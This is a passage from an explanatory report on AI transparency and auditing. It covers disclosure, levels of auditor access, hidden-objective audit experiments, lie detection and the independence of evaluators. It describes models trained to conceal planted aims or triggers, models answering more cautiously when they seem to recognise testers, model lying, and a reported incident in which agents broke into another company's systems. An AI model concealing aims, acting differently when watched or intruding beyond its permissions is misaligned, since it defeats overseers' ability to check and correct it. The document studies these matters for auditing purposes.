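Better enforcement would not make the audits useful to the people they are meant to protect. Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use them, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Someone who needs work can seldom avoid an employer because of an impact ratio as easily as a diner can avoid a restaurant with a C in the window. Labour unions and civil rights groups could make more use of the audits, as community groups did with mortgage data, but they would need far more than 18.

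### When an explanation replaces disclosure

Most people cannot use raw information, but Busuioc and colleagues warn that giving them explanations instead can strengthen secrecy. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the original material, from communication, in which the organisation describes material it keeps hidden. When an organisation communicates, it decides what to mention and how to present it.

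In a precedent from outside AI, the European Central Bank responded to pressure to become more open by arguing that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. Busuioc and colleagues judged that the bank was protecting its control over what it revealed.

Methods such as LIME, which explain a model using a simpler one, can have the same effect if the developer keeps the original model secret. Suppose the software company's credit model relies heavily on postcodes, but its explanation tool lists only debt and missed payments. The plumber would get a clear and plausible explanation, and the company could argue that nobody needed to see the model. Only someone with access to the original model could discover the omission.

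Busuioc and colleagues also criticised the draft EU AI Act because a developer could comply with its rules on instructions for deployers by supplying statistics about the system's outputs, without revealing how the system works. Such statistics give a bank much of what it needs for monitoring, but they are not enough for a reviewer who suspects that they are wrong.

Some scholars argue that raw disclosure serves only experts. Some compare finding the relevant part of a disclosed system to finding a needle in a haystack, while others argue that disclosure gives affected people no sense of control. Someone refused a service by an AI system would prefer a short, honest explanation to a list of the model's weights.

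Busuioc and colleagues accept that ordinary citizens may not understand disclosed material, but argue that journalists, academics and campaign groups can use it to raise the alarm on their behalf. If companies keep their models secret, these groups have to reconstruct them by guesswork before they can look for faults. Citizens still need an explanation, but someone independent needs enough of the original material to check whether that explanation is true. If nobody can check it, the developer gets credit for being open without the risk of being contradicted.

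### What disclosure costs

Disclosure can harm the people who appear in the data. If the bank publishes its refusals by occupation and village, and one village has a single plumber, a neighbour who knows that the plumber applied can tell from the table whether the application was refused. The bank can avoid this by publishing figures only for groups above a certain size, but that also hides errors affecting small groups, so a vetted researcher should be able to see the full table.

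A bank can disclose information about its model without giving up trade secrets by publishing the error rates and showing the model itself only to a regulator or court. But if confidentiality rules forbid the reviewer to reveal even the conclusions, the public learns nothing from the review. The reviewer therefore needs the right to report a fault publicly without revealing the method that caused it.

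How much of a problem gaming is depends on what the system measures. Busuioc and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that, in a well-designed system, attempts to game the score serve the system's purpose. Under the bank's scorecard, a person who cuts debt payments from 40 to 30 per cent of income gains 20 points and is also better able to repay. People also cannot easily game their record of past payments. Poor substitutes for what the system is meant to measure are much easier to exploit. A Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud once used water consumption as an indicator, which a claimant could raise by running a tap.

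A tax office that announced which returns it would audit would help evaders, even if it had chosen the returns well. It could publish its selection rules after finishing the year's audits so that researchers could check them for bias, but this works only if it uses different rules the next year.

Openness can also help attackers. Kemper and Kolkman note that even Reddit, one of the more open companies of its kind, keeps some of its code secret to prevent abuse. Delaying disclosure works well for an ordinary software flaw, because the developer can describe it publicly once customers have installed the fix. Instructions that would help someone make a weapon remain dangerous, so the developer has to limit access to them permanently.

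Scrutiny can also change how people behave. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen discusses the concern that experts who must publish their reasons will invent acceptable ones. Nguyen thinks it is worse that honest experts may start to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow, and so lose much of the benefit of their expertise. An experienced loan officer might sense that a business plan is sound but refuse the loan because writing "it seemed sound" in the file would look bad. The bank could reduce this pressure by judging officers on how their loans turn out and asking other experienced officers to review their reasons. Repayment records would show which officers lend too freely, but not which have become too cautious, because refused loans have no repayment record.

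## Access and evidence that let outsiders check claims

An outsider can check a developer's claim only with evidence that the developer did not select. If a software company claims that its credit model treats self-employed applicants fairly, a regulator could read the company's report, send test applications to the model, examine its weights, or inspect the training data and question the engineers. These methods support different conclusions, and the company decides which of them most reviewers can use.

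### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows its main terms from software testing. A reviewer with black-box access can send inputs to a system and see the outputs. White-box access also lets the reviewer inspect everything inside the model, including its weights and activations, and train it further. Grey-box access lies between the two, so a reviewer might see some activations but no weights. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, internal test results and other information about how the developer built the system. A published model card provides a limited amount of this information.

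| Level | What it can establish about the credit system | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the company claims, and whether the claims are precise enough to test | Whether the claims are true |
| Queries | That a fault exists; how approvals differ between groups in the cases tried | That no fault exists elsewhere; what caused a fault |
| Internals | Which parts of the model influence a score; which inputs are likely to break it | What the company knew; whether borrowers repaid |
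| Training data, records and staff | Where a fault came from; whether test loans were also in the training data | How the current model behaves, unless the reviewer can also run it |

Those with the strongest duty to investigate an AI incident often have the least access to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a regulator or response team investigating after an incident typically has only inputs and outputs, unless the developer and deployer cooperate. Developers also miss some evidence. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests.

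*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to internals, training data and internal test results as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Some regulators can demand more access by law.

### What queries can prove

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal a fault in a system but can never show that it has none. Suppose a reviewer sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests to a chatbot and gets no dangerous answers. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the rate is probably lower. But at a rate of 1 in 2,000, the reviewer would still get none 22 per cent of the time, and a service that answers 10 million requests a day would give 5,000 dangerous answers.

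This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. Someone might have trained the model to misbehave only when a request contains a particular phrase, which random requests would almost never include. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that the results of query tests depend heavily on the evaluator's techniques.

A reviewer who can only send queries to a product tests all its parts together. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if the developer later removes the filter or sells the model without it.

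A reviewer with access to a model's internals can search for faults more efficiently. The model's gradients show how small changes to an input would shift the output, so a program can use them to find inputs that cause failures. The reviewer can also train the model a little further, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer had tried to suppress. This test is especially important before a developer releases the weights openly, because anyone who downloads them can also train the model further.

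A model's internals can even provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter conservative and liberal users by agreeing with their politics. A reviewer could train a small program to guess a user's politics from the model's activations. If the program could not, the model would probably be unable to tailor its answers this way. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the program, since a better one might find what the first one missed.

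*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit should have at least query access. Queries work on every type of model, expose fewer of the company's secrets and test the actual system rather than a description of it. This is compatible with the view that query access is not sufficient. But the paper goes too far in claiming that query results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gave leading models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning text that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

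An auditor could sample real conversations, in which the model has less reason to suspect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this does not help anticipate new problems. Testing and sampling have different weaknesses, so an auditor would do well to use both.

### Searching for a planted aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams search a language model for an aim the researchers had planted in it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send queries, did not.

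The experiment shows that skilled people can find a hidden aim when they have enough access, but it was very small. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the query-only team. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment also does not show which mattered more.

A larger test has since produced a different result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), including Marks, planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, in 56 versions of a language model and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI agent, instead of human teams, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess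 was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 per cent with its best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to investigate, but on harder ones they helped little or made results worse.

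*AuditBench* does not show that queries are enough. Unlike the earlier experiment, it gave the agent no tool for accessing the training data, and that access may have been decisive. The agent also used some tools too rarely or failed to draw the right conclusions from their output, so a skilled person might learn more from the same internals. An ordinary chat window does not allow the kind of queries that were most useful, so a regulator negotiating for query access should ask to use the model without the chat format.

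Even the best tool missed the hidden behaviour 42 per cent of the time. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden aim, and that an audit finds 58 per cent of such aims and produces no false alarms. A clean result would lower the chance that a particular model has a hidden aim from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. That is a useful reduction, but readers cannot calculate it if the auditor reports only "no hidden aims found".

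### Matching access to the question

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) helps explain why such experiments disagree. The paper simulates three kinds of audit and varies how much of the model the auditor can see, how many queries they can send, and how large a program they use to analyse the results.

The first audit measured the difference between two groups' average results. If a credit model approves 70 per cent of one group and 62 per cent of another, the gap is 8 percentage points. With a large enough analysis program, sending more queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 points, while seeing more of the model reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs. The simulated models were tiny, with five inputs each, but the same reasoning applies to larger ones.

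In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The simulation partly supports it for gaps between groups, since a regulator could measure the approval gap for self-employed applicants without seeing the software company's weights. The regulator would still need the bank's repayment records to find out how often the decisions were wrong, and those records do not cover refused applicants.

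The second audit assumed a dishonest developer. When the auditor sent a test case, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different case. The researchers scored how well the auditor detected these swaps, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions scored 0.5, no matter how many queries they sent. Seeing the model's internals raised the average to about 0.7, which is still poor. The cryptographic proofs that Kroll and colleagues proposed would address the swaps more directly, because the developer would have to prove that each decision came from the model it had committed to.

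The third audit looked for lies by four large language models, and here internals helped greatly:

| What the auditor had | Average score for detecting lies |
|---|---|
| 3,000 replies, no internals | 0.90 |
| 100 replies and one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 replies and one internal layer | 0.98 |

The auditor had practised on lies of the same type. On other types, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some types more access made the results worse. The detectors had probably learned the signs of only one way of lying. An auditor who reports a 98 per cent score should therefore say which type of lie was tested.

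Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. This would also give companies and auditors more to negotiate over. A company that refuses to show its model's weights might agree to unlimited queries, which an auditor could reasonably accept for a fairness audit, but not if it suspects the company of faking the responses.

### Evidence as well as verdicts

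An auditor with good access still has to decide what to publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that it is too early to verify companies' claims on one major question, whether humans might lose control of AI. The claims are too general for anyone to confirm or disprove, no company's claims cover all the important questions, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Cotra calls this evidence transparency.

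Suppose a company says its monitoring reliably catches misbehaviour, and an auditor says this seems reasonable. Neither statement gives a doubtful reader anything to check. If the auditor instead reports that it planted 100 cases of misbehaviour and the monitor caught 70, readers can decide for themselves whether 70 is enough and ask how the auditor chose the cases.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is socially and legally difficult for competitors to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from fast development, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. When an evaluator publishes only a verdict, it is hard to tell whether the investigation was careful or just friendly to the company.

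The third point is more persuasive because Cotra works at METR, one of the evaluators that this norm would expose to criticism. METR's own report from August 2026 shows how fully the idea can be applied. It covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its findings with an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as its authors can.

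That may be true of the reasoning, but readers could not repeat the analysis. METR's work would not count as reproducible by the standard the Foundation Model Transparency Index applies to developers, which requires both prompts and code. Some of the limits came from the terms of the investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

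An auditor's verdict is more useful when people agree on the standard. The bank does not need to read every test of its credit system if an auditor confirms that the error rate among self-employed applicants is below 3 per cent, because "error rate" has a clear meaning and other auditors could measure it the same way. Even then, the auditor should publish how many cases it checked and how it chose them.

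### Questions that each role needs answered

Evidence that satisfies an auditor may not answer an applicant's question. Brännström and colleagues proposed a definition in October 2026 under which transparency depends on the questions that people in each role legitimately ask. They describe a role by those questions, by what people in it know about how the system works, and by which records of actual cases they can see. Without those records, a loan officer who knows how the system works can say that missed payments lower a score, but not whether they lowered a particular applicant's score.

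A question is fully answered only when the available information rules out every answer but one. Suppose a loan officer can see six factors that feed into a score, but the system also has a hidden fraud check that can override them. The officer cannot conclude that the six factors caused a refusal, even if they seem to explain it fully.

In their study of a municipality's recruitment tool, Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of using it:

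- If the tool only collected applications and checked basic requirements, recruiters could still answer whether a candidate met the criteria for the job.
- If its ranking replaced the recruiters' own first scoring, they could answer only partly.
- If it rejected everyone below a cut-off, they could not answer at all for the rejected candidates, whom no person had assessed.

The municipality's choice therefore affected transparency as much as the product did. The assessment also found two faults that prevented many questions from being answered. The municipality kept few records of its selection meetings, and the tool's supplier sent some candidates' answers to human scorers without marking which ones. Afterwards, the municipality began to record informal decisions, and the supplier had to disclose which candidates people had scored. One of the researchers co-owns the firm that was paid to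 carry out the assessment and so had an interest in the method's success, but both changes were concrete.

The two faults needed different remedies. No file contained the reasons behind the unrecorded decisions, so the municipality had to start recording its reasons. The supplier already knew who had scored each candidate and only had to pass that on.

The following table applies this approach to the credit system and adds a test of understanding for each role, which the original framework leaves out:

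| Role | Legitimate question | Evidence that answers it | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why was I refused, and what could I correct or change? | The data used, the score, the cut-off and several changes that would have led to approval | Finds an error planted in a sample file and says whether correcting it would reverse the refusal |
| Loan officer | Should I follow this recommendation? | Main factors with links to records; error rates for similar applicants | Picks out the wrong recommendations among past cases with known outcomes |
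| Lender | Does the system still perform as promised? | Promised and actual default rates by version; results from a sample of applicants below the cut-off | Spots a simulated decline and names the version responsible |
| Regulator | Does the system wrongly refuse some groups more than others? | Its own queries; decisions and repayments by group; the same sample below the cut-off | Predicts which groups a new sample will show to have the most errors |
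| Developer | What caused this fault, and will the repair work? | Weights, training data, version history and the bank's results | Finds a planted fault and predicts which scores its repair will change |

The bank cannot sensibly examine every refused applicant, but it can test its refusal letters on volunteers with invented applications and rewrite the letters if most volunteers fail to find the error.

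### Starting from the audience

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, also begin with the people who need information. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted recommendations on corporate disclosure, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the non-profit. They advise companies to decide who a report is for and which decision it should inform, then include everything "material", meaning anything whose omission or misstatement could reasonably be expected to influence that decision. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule, using the same measures each time, so readers can compare results across years and companies.

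The two approaches would often lead to the same disclosures, but they differ over people who have rights but little influence. Much of Allison-Hope and Wallace's work concerns investors. If wrongly refusing 60 plumbers costs the bank almost nothing, an investor could reasonably ignore it. A report for investors could leave it out and still meet their test, although the plumbers have every right to ask about it. Starting from rights and duties protects against this omission. Allison-Hope and Wallace's advice on regular, comparable reporting fills a gap in the rights-based approach, since a single answer does not show whether the system is getting worse.

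Current transparency practices appear to serve AI builders best. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 53 per cent of builders said these practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49 per cent of policymakers and 28 per cent of ordinary users. All three groups wanted transparency to achieve similar things, mainly accuracy and privacy, so the gap comes more from the practices than from differing goals.

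### Independence, skill and pay

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its main conditions are:

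- AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Companies admit several evaluators with different expertise, who may publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact material only for a limited time, to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
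- Companies do not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding continues.
- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

The last condition is important because auditors mainly need people who can tell them which documents matter. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as one with none.

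Companies have accepted these ideas more readily in public than in negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Observers might prevent leaks, but an engineer is unlikely to describe a colleague's shortcuts in front of one. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

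Long stays inside a company can also weaken auditors' independence. Chiodo warns that auditors who share an office and socialise with the staff may find it harder to criticise them. Rotating auditors would help, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions whether the evaluators themselves are independent. Many of the Forum's 12 member organisations share board members, advisers or former employers, and many grew with money from effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds much research on catastrophic risks from AI. These ties do not show that anyone has distorted a finding, but they could lead evaluators to look for the same dangers, with many testing whether a model could help make a weapon and few testing whether it refuses loans unfairly. The letter's call for varied expertise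 addresses this problem only if companies also admit evaluators without these ties.

There may not be enough qualified evaluators. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can examine that role's work. AI companies compete for the same experts. Reuters reports talks that covered barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but make any shortage worse.

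Paying auditors a fixed fee removes the reward for a favourable finding, but an auditor the company chose may still hope for another contract. If developers paid into a common fund and a regulator assigned the auditors, the company could not reward leniency with more work. For the credit system, an auditor picked and paid by the software company could do routine checks, as long as the regulator occasionally repeats a check with its own staff.

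### The case for confidential access

Many of the costs of disclosure arise because everyone receives the same material. A reviewer who works under a duty of confidentiality can examine weights, customers' records and dangerous test results that a company should not put on a website. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical.** The reviewer sends analyses to the company's servers, which run them on the model without releasing the weights. The reviewer can first develop the analyses on a mock version of the model and data.
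- **Physical.** The reviewer works in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site in a similar way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- **Legal.** Contracts and professional rules punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

Even with these safeguards, some results can let a reviewer reconstruct parts of a model, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They also point out that AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers, who may carry more secrets to a competitor than an auditor would.

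Confidential access is therefore a better basis for checking claims than publishing everything, but the public has to trust the reviewer. Casper and colleagues argue that for this trust to be reasonable, auditors must at least disclose what access they had and which methods they used. A finding of no discrimination is stronger evidence if the auditor spent a month with the model, the training data and the staff than if they only ran 100 queries.

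Redaction is the hardest part to settle. Reuters reports that the evidence needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with material that companies regard as important intellectual property. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but the company would still decide what counts as proprietary. AI audits could follow the Court of Justice of the European Union's approach to credit scores, in which an authority or court sees the disputed material and decides what must be disclosed. If the software company wanted to remove a table of error rates because the table revealed something about the model's design, the regulator could read it in full, keep the design secret and publish the error rate for self-employed applicants.
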